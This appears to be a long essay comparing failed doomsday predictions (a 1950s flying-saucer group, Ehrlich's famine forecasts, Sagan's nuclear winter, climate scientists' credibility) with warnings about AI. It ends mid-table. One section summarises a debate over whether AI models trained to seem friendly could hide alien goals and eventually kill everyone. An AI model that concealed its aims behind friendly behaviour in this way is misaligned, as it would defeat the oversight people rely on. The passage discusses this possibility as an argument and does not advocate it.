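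Kelly objects that surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that have disappeared. According to Kelly, two of Melton's five examples of survival fell apart immediately, a third lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth. A Canadian group that Dawson listed as a survivor had already ceased to exist, according to Dawson's own source.

This evidence suggests that people who have committed themselves publicly, especially leaders, will often explain a failure away instead of admitting it. Their followers may accept the explanation, ignore it or leave. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that failure strengthens belief.

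### Sacrifice, belonging and a special role

Melton thinks Festinger and his colleagues misunderstood what kept such groups together. Outsiders notice the prediction, but members also share a worldview, rituals and friendships, and a failed date threatens only part of this. Members may also see themselves as key figures in cosmic history, the faithful few who will survive when everyone else perishes. Martin's group offered visitors that role. Laughead told some teenage boys who came to the house that only 144,000 people would be saved, looked them in the eye and said, "that's pretty select, isn't it?"

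The role must have appealed especially to people with little standing elsewhere. Jensen was in the Montana State Prison, soon after his conviction for molesting a fifteen-year-old patient, when he had a revelation that he was a figure promised in the Bible. Balch and colleagues see this as a classic case of a founder making up for the collapse of his self-image.

Laughead had professional standing to lose. Michigan State University's health centre forced him out shortly before the predicted flood because he had tried to convert student patients. Researchers call conduct of this kind a credibility-enhancing display, meaning that it would make little sense unless the person believed what they said. It is good evidence that Laughead was sincere at the time, but he told Riecken that he had given up so much that he felt unable to doubt. His losses may therefore have helped to keep him convinced,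 and sacrifices like his can make people worse judges of whether they were right.

Martin's motive is harder to identify. Her husband told an observer that she lived by publicity, and her group gave her an authority that few housewives had in 1954. After the newspapers ridiculed her, she dropped the prophecy and found new followers, as someone who wanted status might. But a sincere believer in the space beings could also have decided that she had misunderstood one message. People could judge the prophecy without knowing her motive, because it had a specific date.

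### Geraci's "apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, applied the comparison to artificial intelligence in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He found the main features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses in popular books by futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Ancient believers who felt alienated from the world expected God to end history, create a new world and give them glorified bodies. In the futurists' version, evolution, rather than God, guarantees the new world, and people upload their minds into machines and live in perfect virtual bodies.

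But Moravec and Kurzweil were optimists, and Geraci's account fits their promise of paradise better than it fits a warning of extinction. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends it to "doomers", a usually dismissive label for people who think a catastrophe from AI is likely. Thelot describes a six-stage pattern: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the prophecy is that AI will free people from their mortal bodies, the threat is a superintelligent machine that doesn't share human values, and the rescuer is the researcher who works out how to give it those values. This combines the optimists' hopes with the fears of people who warn of catastrophe, although some people hold both.

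Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties, but the resemblance can't support that conclusion. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. Astronomers who found a real asteroid heading for Earth would fit much of the same pattern, and anyone deciding whether to listen to them would have to look at their measurements.

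Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 dates on which people expected the apocalypse. That is a poor record, though nobody would be left to list a correct prediction of human extinction. Martin predicted a flood, and Chase repeatedly predicted the destruction of New York. Both events would have left witnesses, so the failure of these predictions is evidence against the methods behind them.

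The religious framing may have effects even if it has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that talk of AI as world-ending or world-saving can mobilise people and so change how governments and companies handle AI.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

In November 2025 three founders of the AI company Mechanize made a more specific criticism. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. The founders have a stake in the matter, since they begin the essay by noting that critics accuse their work of endangering the world.

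Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI trained by present methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, much as evolution gave humans tastes that nobody could have predicted from natural selection. They say that such an AI, once powerful enough, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own aims. Barnett and colleagues reply that this theory makes no testable predictions about weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares say that chatbots behave well because training taught them to seem friendly, so their behaviour reveals little about their motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning could be used to suspect a colleague who brings in home-made cookies of planning to poison the office. They call the book's method closer to theology than to science because it relies on parables and long chains of abstract reasoning about beings that don't exist.

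The cookie example relies on our knowledge that colleagues very rarely poison anyone. The two sides dispute whether we know anything comparable about an AI's motives. Barnett and colleagues also count the good behaviour of existing chatbots as evidence *against* the theory. If they are right to do so, the theory does predict something about present systems, and they should complain that it looks false, not that nobody can test it. They make a stronger point when they say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easily developers could make them act in a friendly way, and then insisted that their views had been compatible with this all along. That would resemble the reinterpretation Melton describes. Comparing what the two men wrote beforehand with what happened would settle whether they are right.

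Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a supporter reposted the essay, raised several objections. One was that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, in which case a logical argument is the only warning. This is a fair point about evidence, but it gives outsiders no way to tell a sound argument from an ingenious mistake. Another reader, who found the case for doom fairly convincing, thought the book had presented it badly and wanted critics to answer the best version. In that version, a very powerful AI could be disastrous even if its preferences were not alien but only somewhat different from humanity's.

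A third objection concerned evolution. Barnett and colleagues say natural selection can alter only the genome, while AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly, which makes the result far more predictable. The reader replied that developers only write a fairly simple rule for scoring the AI's output, and an automatic procedure then chooses each adjustment, so the developers' control may be no finer than evolution's.

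Two people in the discussion began to negotiate a bet. Someone who expects the world to end has no use for winnings paid afterwards, so the sceptic would pay the believer $1,000 immediately. At the end of 2034, if money still mattered, the believer would repay twice that amount, adjusted for the growth of world stock markets. On a simple calculation, the believer gains on average only if the chance that money will have stopped mattering by then is above 50%. The sceptic guessed that there was a 25% chance that ordinary problems would prevent repayment, and would still expect to get back 1.5 times what the money would have been worth if invested in shares. Both could therefore think it a good deal. However, the believer thought money would stop mattering if there were limitless abundance as well as if everyone were dead, so taking the bet would be a sign of expecting enormous change, but not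 necessarily extinction.

### How far the comparison goes

Both cases involve urgent warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers will have only one try at making a superintelligent AI safe, while Barnett and colleagues expect many intermediate stages at which people can notice and fix problems. But anyone who warns of a real and imminent danger will also sound urgent.

People who work on AI risk can also see themselves as a small group on whom the future depends. This flattering role may make the belief harder to give up, which is partly why critics have applied cult checklists to LessWrong, a forum where many of the arguments developed. Unlike Martin's followers, who expected to fly away while others drowned, Yudkowsky and Soares expect to die with everyone else. Thelot's question of who gets to be saved applies better to futurists who hope to upload their minds.

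Many people who warn about AI give a probability, which Martin did not. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about 10%. A forecaster who gives such odds would have no failed prophecy to explain away if the catastrophe didn't happen. This is less true of Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows no exceptions.

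Most people who warn of catastrophe from AI also avoid naming a day. This is sensible if they don't know one, but it deprives listeners of the simple test that Martin's neighbours had on the morning of 21 December. Festinger's theory therefore hardly applies to them, since it concerns beliefs specific enough for events to refute. A critic who says that AI warnings are unfalsifiable can't also say that their supporters are behaving like people whose prophecy has failed, unless the critic can point to a particular prediction that did.

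Outsiders can also examine the arguments for AI risk, whereas Martin's followers had to trust messages that only she and a few other mediums could receive. Many of those followers already believed in the occult. The case for AI risk is set out in books and papers, and sympathetic readers find fault with it in the forum discussion. Some eminent AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, share the concern, although others, such as Yann LeCun, do not. Jedlička describes expert opinion as ranging from very optimistic to very pessimistic. The agreement of outside scientists is stronger evidence when they have worked through the arguments themselves than when they have followed a respected colleague.

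## Overpopulation and nuclear winter: two scientists who warned the public

Paul Ehrlich and Carl Sagan had the scientific training that Dorothy Martin lacked, and both were famous from American television. Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, predicted in 1968 that population growth would soon cause enormous famines. Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell, warned in 1983 that smoke from a nuclear war could darken the sky and freeze the land. The famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen. There has been no nuclear war to test Sagan's warning, and scientists still disagree about it.

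### What Ehrlich predicted

Ehrlich began his career studying butterflies. The Royal Society's *Professor Paul Ehrlich ForMemRS* credits him and Peter Raven with the concept of coevolution, in which closely interacting species evolve in response to each other. *The Population Bomb*, which he wrote with his wife Anne, made him a celebrity. According to Stanford University's *Q&A*, he took part in more than 1,000 news and television segments, including over 20 appearances on *The Tonight Show*, then the leading American talk show.

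In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) based his warning on how quickly populations double. A population that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, rather than 50, because the added people have children of their own. By his figures, the world's population was doubling about every 35 years, and Kenya's every 23. A poor country whose population doubles in 25 years must double its food, roads, buildings and doctors in that time just to keep its standard of living from falling. Ehrlich thought that food production in poor countries was already falling behind population growth and that mass starvation would follow.

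Ehrlich correctly calculated that after 900 years of such growth there would be about 100 people for every square yard of the Earth's surface, including the sea. He called the assumption that growth would continue that long absurd, because it would have to stop well before then. He was wrong to expect famine to stop it within the next twenty years.

The revised edition of 1971 predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and 1980s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". It also predicted that at least ten million would starve in each year of the 1970s, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The death rate fell instead. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed millions, but not hundreds of millions. The toll would be far higher if it included every child who died of disease partly because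 of malnutrition, but child deaths were falling too. Farmers had planted new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice, and in most countries couples began to have fewer children.

Ehrlich had written that the famine would happen whatever anyone did, which left him no room for error. He also wanted governments to control population "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". Dorling (2026) says in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies in other countries. A mistaken warning can therefore do much more harm than wasting the effort of those who respond to it.

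Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and writers disagreed about his motives. *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), a hostile obituary in the Washington Examiner, suggested that he became a "professional misanthrope" partly because it paid well. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, wrote that Ehrlich believed scientists had a responsibility to speak out. His fame, book sales and decades of warnings fit both accounts, and the forecast failed whatever his motives were.

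### The bet on five metals

In 1980 Ehrlich bet money on his views. The economist Julian Simon believed that human ingenuity would keep making natural resources cheaper, and he offered to bet on it with anyone. His opponent could choose the raw materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich accepted, along with the scientists John Harte and John Holdren, and they chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal at September 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it.

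A bet can be a costly signal because someone who privately doubts their own forecast expects to lose money on it. If Ehrlich had secretly thought the metals would become 20% cheaper, he would have expected to lose $200. That was a small sum for a man with a bestselling book to defend, so the money was weak evidence of his sincerity. The publicity made losing worse, since both men knew that the loser would hear about it for the rest of his life.

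Simon's side of the bet was the stronger signal. He let his opponents choose the metals, which would have been foolish if he had believed only a few resources were getting cheaper. He also took the larger risk. He could win at most $1,000, and only if the metals became free, but his potential losses were unlimited. *Better lucky than good* treats the bet as a short sale, in which an investor sells borrowed assets and profits if they cost less to buy back.

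By 1990 all five metals were cheaper in real terms. The basket had lost about 58% of its value, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Many people took this as proof that the world was not running out of resources, and the story appears in most environmental economics textbooks.

In *Luck or Skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) checked how the bet would have gone at other times. They used American prices for the same five metals from 1900 to 2007, starting an imaginary bet each year.

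| Length of bet | Number of periods | Share Ehrlich would have won | Average change in the basket's real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 98 | 61.2% | +10.5% |
| 25 years | 83 | 59.0% | +13.8% |

The decade Simon bet on was one of the fifteen worst for Ehrlich's side. Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky, and that it is wrong to use his victory as an argument against environmental regulation.

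Simon clearly seems to have been lucky, but the 61% is weaker evidence for Ehrlich than it looks. The period from 1900 to 1910 shares nine years with the period from 1901 to 1911, so the 98 bets cover only about ten separate decades. In an earlier study, which Kiel and colleagues cite, Simon would have won five of ten decades, as well as a bet over the whole century. The records also end in 2007, during a boom in metal prices, which favoured Ehrlich in the last few periods. Neither man could have been confident of winning a ten-year bet.

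Metal prices also depend on much besides scarcity, including recessions, speculation and cartels. The price of tin, for example, fell when the international tin cartel collapsed in 1985. Even a perfect measure of tin's scarcity would have been little help in judging whether people in India had enough to eat.

Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets in 1995, and he refused them all. According to *Truth Serum*, his critics thought he had lost his nerve. Simon replied that the new bets weren't really about human welfare. He compared himself to someone who predicts that athletes will do better at the next Olympics than at the last, and whose opponents will only bet on the condition of the track. His objection was reasonable, but it applies equally to the metals bet. People who bet on the future have to agree on a measure, and each side prefers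 one that it expects to go its way. Refusing a bet is therefore poor evidence of insincerity unless the terms match what the person has claimed.

### Nuclear winter in a Sunday magazine

In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan modelled what smoke from a nuclear war would do to the climate. Burning cities send soot high into the air, where it absorbs sunlight, warming the upper air and leaving the ground cold and dark. If the soot reaches the stratosphere, above the clouds, rain can't wash it out and it may stay there for years. In the model, land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C after a war with several thousand megatons of explosives. Even 100 megatons dropped on cities could cause months of frost.

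The team published these results in *Science* on 23 December 1983, but Sagan had already described them on 30 October in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States. He was probably the best-known scientist in the world. His former student Morrison (2014) writes in *Carl Sagan*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, that more than 400 million people saw Sagan's television series *Cosmos*. Morrison also credits him with coining the term "nuclear winter", although most accounts credit Turco. Ehrlich joined the campaign as lead author of a companion paper in *Science* on how the cold and dark would affect living things.

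Sagan had reasons not to wait. The superpowers were building more weapons, and if war was possible at any time, every week of delay left the public ignorant of a danger they faced. About a hundred scientists had already discussed the work at a private meeting in April. But readers of *Parade* could not examine the assumptions, and outside scientists could not publish an informed reply until later, when the most frightening version of the warning was already famous.

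The model also simplified the atmosphere to a single column of air, with no winds to spread the smoke unevenly and no sea air to warm the land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* that a three-dimensional model gave a milder and shorter cooling, which people began to call "nuclear autumn". They thought the worst global outcomes were extremely unlikely, though the effects on farming could still be severe. Schneider campaigned publicly about global warming and later joined Ehrlich in challenging Simon, so his criticism went against his known leaning and deserved extra weight.

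Sagan hardly needed the attention. By Morrison's account, *Cosmos* had already made him rich and famous, and his work on nuclear winter took up his time and lost him friends. At a meeting of the scientists preparing to photograph Jupiter from the Galileo spacecraft, he said he had enjoyed himself but could do no more on the project, because all his time was committed to "saving the world from nuclear war". That is good evidence that he was sincere, but his commitment may also have made him slower to notice a mistake, as Charles Laughead's may have done.

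### The oil fires in Kuwait

In January 1991, Sagan warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Iraqi troops then set fire to more than 600 wells. The sky over the Gulf went dark at midday and temperatures there dropped by several degrees, but most of the smoke stayed low, and Asia's harvests were unharmed. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), Sagan listed the forecast among his own mistakes.

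The Kuwait oil fires clearly count against Sagan's judgement about how smoke rises, and he had made his forecast in public with little sign of doubt. They are weaker evidence about burning cities, although critics have treated them as a refutation of nuclear winter. The wells were separate fires scattered over a desert, whereas a nuclear explosion could ignite many square kilometres at once, and a single huge fire produces a much stronger updraught. Sagan should have seen this difference before he made the forecast.

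Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 provided better evidence, and both sides have used it. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, cites satellite measurements showing that the smoke kept rising after it reached the stratosphere, because the sun heated the dark particles and the air around them. This supports an important step in the theory. Sceptics reply that the smoke disappeared sooner than the models had predicted. But forest smoke is mostly organic material, and city smoke might contain a larger share of black soot, which absorbs more sunlight and may last longer.

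### What newer models show

Modern climate models still produce a nuclear winter if they start with enough soot. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes recent simulations of a large war, in which abrupt cooling begins within weeks, affects both hemispheres, and is at its worst two to three years later. These models include the winds and oceans that the 1983 version lacked. Researchers mainly dispute how much soot a war would put into the stratosphere in the first place, which a climate model can't tell them. A simple version of the calculation is:

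soot in the stratosphere = number of burning targets × area burned at each × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that turns to soot × share of soot that rises high enough

Suppose each of these five figures could be wrong by a factor of two. If all the errors went the same way, the answer would be wrong by a factor of 32. More typically, it would be wrong by a factor of about five, which could be the difference between a few poor harvests and worldwide famine.

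The most thorough recent review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found serious gaps in several of these figures. Scientists know little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, or how much of the rising soot would be washed out by rain. Many earlier studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of warheads, more than today's arsenals hold, and some assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, though it would more likely use half. The review committee proposed a scenario with 2,000 warheads for future studies of a large war.

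The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how cold any of its scenarios would be, so its work does not prove that nuclear winter is real or that it is a myth. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate*, describes scientists as divided. A fair reading is that Sagan and his colleagues identified a real mechanism but were too confident about the size of its effect. A war large enough to burn many cities could still cause a catastrophic loss of food, but nobody can say with much precision how large it would have to be.

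### Sagan and the National Academy

In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences, which elects members for their research, rejected Sagan's nomination. In *Popular & Pilloried*, a tribute to Sagan, the physicist Benford says that the astronomers voted for him but other sections, notably the particle physicists, voted against. Some opponents called Sagan arrogant or said his research was not good enough. Benford thinks that envy also played some role. A prominent particle physicist once told him that a new vote would have the same result.

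Benford's account of the vote is second-hand, and the voters did not publish their reasons. The warning about nuclear winter may have hurt Sagan. Morrison says the dispute made him many enemies, among them the physicist Edward Teller, who supported the missile defence programme that Sagan opposed. But his colleagues' dislike had older causes. Harvard refused him tenure in the 1960s, long before nuclear winter or *Cosmos*, when he was already giving popular lectures and working on subjects that many astronomers thought barely respectable. Two years after rejecting him, the Academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal, which honoured his work for the public as well as his research.

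The same Academy elected Ehrlich in the 1980s, and the Royal Society made him a Foreign Member, even though he was constantly on television and his best-known prediction had failed more plainly than anything Sagan said. Stanford University's obituary, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), mentions many other prestigious awards. His colleagues may have judged his work on evolution separately from his forecasts. If so, a scientist's honours are a poor guide to whether the public should believe their warnings, because the honours may be for other work.

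### Does fame harm a scientist's career?

Researchers named the "Sagan effect" after this history. The National Academies' *The case for the science popularizer* (2024) quotes the neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde, who defines it as the perception that popular, visible scientists are worse academics than those who avoid the public. People also use the term for the damage this perception does to careers.

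Sagan published more than people thought. Morrison counts more than 300 papers, or about ten a year, and another biographer, Michael Shermer, put the figure at one a month. Most were collaborations in which Sagan supplied ideas and left the details to others, so a sceptical colleague could still have questioned how much of the work was his. In the 1980s he also had less time for research.

The largest study of the question, *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically* (Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues, 2008), examined the records of 3,659 researchers at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Those who had done any popular work published 2.38 papers a year, against an average of 2.28. The difference is small, and popular work may not have caused it. Senior scientists did more popular work than others of the same age, perhaps because journalists seek out people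 who are already eminent. A survey in thirteen countries also found that scientists who wrote for the public published more research than most of their peers.

Jensen's team then looked at promotions to senior posts between 2004 and 2006. Popular work made little difference to them. Its effects were mostly positive but seldom statistically significant, and the overall benefit came mainly from the life sciences.

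However, the study counted a scientist as active after one event in three years, such as a talk at a school, and only about 4% of CNRS researchers had done ten or more. An average over thousands of occasional speakers can't show what happens to someone as famous as Sagan, and hardly any of these speakers were predicting a catastrophe.

For Scientific American's *Scientists Should Speak Out More* (2016), Martinez-Conde and two co-authors contacted 190 prominent popularisers and received 81 replies. Many said public work had helped their careers, others reported mixed effects, and a few had suffered badly. One researcher, who asked for a false name, stopped talking to the press after reviewers rejected his grant applications and complained that his work was "overexposed". Even successful popularisers, including the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Daniel Gilbert, advised young scientists to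 wait until they had tenure. The survey was informal and included only active scientists, so it could easily have missed people whose careers ended because of publicity.

The penalty may depend on how a scientist becomes visible. *Understanding high-achieving publicly engaged scientists' commitment to engage* (2022) describes interviews by Rödder in which scientists approved of a colleague's publicity if the colleague had credible research, held a prominent post, and had waited for the media to call. Someone who wants to warn the public of a neglected danger usually can't meet the last condition, because journalists don't yet know to ask about it. Sagan had the research and the post, but he took nuclear winter to *Parade* himself. If Rödder is right, scientists may face more disapproval for warning people than for explaining black holes when a journalist asks, and the French study would not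 have detected this difference.

### The argument from failed predictions

People who think the public should discount the next prediction of catastrophe often cite Ehrlich's predictions of famine. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor traces popular fears of catastrophe back to the end of the First World War. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attack from the air. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, much the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Since then people have feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, the exhaustion of minerals, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

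Landau-Taylor thinks these fears spread in a similar way. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their logic is usually sound. Some of them then tell the public that it could happen within a decade or two, which requires much looser assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists leave out the remaining caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument.

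Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a probability. If *s* out of *n* past predictions came true, the rule gives the next one a chance of (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Landau-Taylor's list has seven fears besides AI. If none of them came true, the next has a chance of 1 in 9, or about 11%, which is hardly reassuring and is close to Toby Ord's estimate for AI. But before there is any record, the rule gives the first prediction a chance of one in two, which is far too high for the end of civilisation. A listener who started at one in a thousand would end up far below 11%, mostly because of that lower starting point.

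It is also doubtful that all seven failed. Sagan described what would happen if many cities burned, and they haven't. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that popularized the fear of running out of resources, gave its main forecast a horizon of about a hundred years, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong. Global warming is still under way. Baldwin and Ehrlich made the clearest mistakes, because the war Baldwin spoke of and the decades Ehrlich spoke of are over.

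Landau-Taylor's better argument is that stories of technological doom have a huge audience. This gives people a reason to distrust a new warning as they would a publicity-seeker's word, but not to ignore an argument they can check. Landau-Taylor accepts this, saying that each prediction needs to be evaluated on its technical merits and that technology's power to destroy has continued to grow.

### Replies to the argument

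One reply is that some of these disasters were averted because people acted on the warnings. Landau-Taylor grants that wealthy countries cleaned up their smog and rivers because governments required it, and that industry replaced the chlorofluorocarbons that were destroying the ozone layer. The ozone case is especially strong because scientists had measured the damage over Antarctica before governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the amount of these chemicals in the air later fell.

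Ehrlich can't use this defence for the famines, since he said they would come despite any crash programme. For nuclear war it is plausible but hard to prove. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the nuclear-winter models had spurred him to act, and Sagan believed they had helped to end the Cold War. But the Soviet Union had other reasons to stop the arms race, such as its failing economy, and politicians do not always remember their motives accurately. Dorothy Martin also had an explanation for why her predicted flood did not come, so someone who says that a warning prevented a disaster needs separate evidence that the danger was real and that the response reduced it.

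A second reply is that low-probability warnings should mostly come to nothing. If seven independent warnings each correctly gave a 10% chance of catastrophe, there would be a 48% chance (0.9^7) that none came true. If each correctly gave 90%, that chance would be one in ten million. A record of failed warnings therefore counts heavily against confident forecasters but barely against cautious ones. Landau-Taylor complains that cautious experts also benefit from this, because they are never publicly wrong and still lend their authority to popularisers who leave out the caveats. He has a point, and experts could answer it by correcting exaggerations on their own side. The defence also limits what warners can demand, because someone who called for compulsory birth control as though famine were certain cannot later say that they were only warning of a 10% chance.

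The last reply is that a list of extinction predictions can contain only failures, because nobody would be alive to list one that came true. If the inhabitants of 1,000 planets hear seven extinction warnings, each with a 10% chance of coming true, about 478 of those populations will survive. On another 1,000 planets, where all seven warnings are baseless, every population will survive. Survivors in both groups will look back on seven false alarms.

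Philosophers disagree about what those survivors should conclude. Some say the survivors have learned nothing about which kind of planet they live on, since they could not have observed anything except survival. Others point out that most survivors live on the safe planets. On that view, a survivor who first thought the two kinds equally likely should now put the chance of being on a dangerous planet at 32% (478 ÷ 1,478). Survival would then be mildly reassuring, though much less so than a list of seven failures suggests.

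This reply covers very few of the predictions on Landau-Taylor's list. Famine, air raids, pollution and rising seas would all leave many survivors, as would nuclear winter in most versions. Many dangers that could cause extinction would probably cause smaller disasters first, and survivors could count those. Anyone who uses this reply to defend a warning should be able to point to such disasters or explain why there would be none.

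## Climate scientists: conduct, tone and party

Researchers have studied the audience for warnings about global warming more closely than the audience for any other fear on Landau-Taylor's list. They have tested whether people believe a climate scientist who lives in a big house, campaigns for a policy or describes a terrifying future. Few climate scientists expect warming to wipe out humanity, so these experiments mostly concern warnings of serious harm, not of existential risk.

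Global warming became front-page news in the United States on 23 June 1988, when James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, testified to a Senate committee. He said he was 99% confident that the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. Many colleagues thought he had spoken too soon, and the journal *Science* ran an article headed "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". The Earth kept warming, though more slowly than in Hansen's middle scenario, mainly because he had overestimated how fast some greenhouse gases would build up.

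Republicans and Democrats did not at first differ much over climate warnings. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised during his 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect. In 2001 about half of Republicans and 60% of Democrats told the polling company Gallup that the effects of warming had already begun. By 2010, according to the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap, the figures were about 30% and 70%. The scientific evidence became stronger over those years, so it can't explain why Republicans grew more doubtful.

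### A scientist's own carbon footprint

After Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, released the film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, critics attacked him for how much energy his house used. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, tested the effect of such attacks. They asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher, who advised the audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. He also recommended one of six government policies, such as a carbon tax. Someone then asked about his own home. In one version he had a modest house, a low energy bill and green electricity. In the other he had a large house and a high bill, and hadn't got round to switching to green electricity.

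On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher's credibility averaged 0.51 in the first version and 0.07 in the second. In an experiment the team published in 2016, the averages were 0.55 and 0.00.

Part of this gap comes from how the team measured credibility. Participants rated six statements, including one that the researcher's behaviour matched his advice, which is plainly false of the man in the large house. If agreement with that statement alone fell by three points on its five-point scale, it would account for 0.25 of the 0.44 difference. The other statements covered matters such as his sincerity and the quality of his advice, so the wording doesn't explain the whole result, but the result probably exaggerates how far people stopped trusting his science.

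Support for the policies fell much less than ratings of the researcher did. It fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the six policies, and hardly changed for renewable energy. The smaller effect on policy support seems roughly right, since a carbon tax works equally well whether or not its advocate lives in a large house.

Attari and colleagues also report that 26 of the 34 people who found the researcher least credible opposed a carbon tax, while 69 of the 81 who found him most credible supported it. These figures don't show that his credibility persuaded people to support the tax, because someone who already dislikes carbon taxes has a reason to think badly of anyone who proposes one. Similarly, people trusted a source less after it praised valium as a cough remedy.

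According to Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, listeners reacted more strongly to a scientist's home energy use than to his flying, although flying contributes far more to a typical researcher's carbon footprint. They may have excused the flights as part of the job, or a large house may look more self-indulgent.

Cutting back on flying restored most of the credibility a researcher had lost. In a further study with 1,772 people, some read that the researcher used to fly all over the world but now flew for only two trips a year and gave his other talks by video. They found him about as credible as a researcher who had always had a small carbon footprint.

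### Actions as evidence of belief

Charles Laughead's sacrifice of his career was a credibility-enhancing display. The term refers to an act that a believer expects to benefit from and a non-believer expects to suffer from. In the standard example, anyone can say that a certain mushroom is safe to eat, but only a believer will eat it.

Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018), looked for this effect in a campaign that offered households in Connecticut a group discount on solar panels. Each of 58 towns had a volunteer organiser. The minority of organisers who bought panels through the campaign themselves recruited 62.8% more households than the rest. A near-final draft of the article gave 38%, from 56 towns, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

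Enthusiastic organisers might have both bought panels and recruited well, without the purchase causing the recruitment. To address this, the team compared organisers whose roofs suited panels with those whose roofs were too shaded or the wrong shape, a difference that should be unrelated to enthusiasm. Organisers with suitable roofs bought panels more often, and their towns also installed more. From this comparison, the draft estimates that an organiser's own purchase led to about 27 extra installations in the town. The weak point is that trees shading an organiser's roof may also shade the neighbours' roofs, although the simpler comparison held up when the team allowed for the number of suitable homes in each town.

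The team then ran experiments online. Among 200 people, those who read that the organiser had bought panels rated their own likelihood of buying at 5.06 out of 7, compared with 3.97 when he had not. Another 399 people also imagined overhearing him say privately what he thought of solar power. Their average was 4.89 when he had not bought panels but sincerely admired them, and 2.46 when he had bought them but privately thought them a poor deal. So participants were using his purchase to work out what he believed more than they were punishing hypocrisy, and the purchase mattered much less to them once they knew his opinion.

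Whether a scientist flies is a worse guide to their beliefs than whether an organiser has solar panels. Panels usually save their owner money after some years, so an organiser who doesn't buy them may doubt the savings. A scientist who stops flying bears all the inconvenience and gets almost none of the benefit, because one person's emissions barely affect the climate. A scientist could therefore be certain that warming is dangerous, keep flying, and vote for a law that made everyone fly less. They may be less devoted to the cause than they sound, but their flying is weak evidence that they doubt the science. Buying a house on a low-lying beach would be better evidence.

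### Can an advocate be too green?

Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, asked whether an advocate's environmentally faultless lifestyle might put people off. They analysed answers from 2,204 Americans about an invented advocate, Katherine Branner, who recommended a renewable electricity plan that cost about 10% more than the standard one. Half read that she was a leading scientist giving a talk, and half that she was a neighbour.

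Branner described her own habits in one of three ways. In the wasteful version, she had one of the least efficient homes, ate a lot of meat and had made no effort to avoid flying. In the moderate version, she had signed up for the plan, cut down on meat and avoided flights when she could. In the strict version, she had a home in the top 1% for efficiency, ate no meat or cheese and never flew.

| Advocate | Lifestyle | Credibility (−1 to +1) | Interest in the plan (1 to 5) |
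|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | Wasteful | 0.18 | 2.57 |
| Scientist | Moderate | 0.56 | 3.08 |
| Scientist | Strict | 0.57 | 2.97 |
| Neighbour | Wasteful | 0.31 | 2.87 |
| Neighbour | Moderate | 0.59 | 3.05 |
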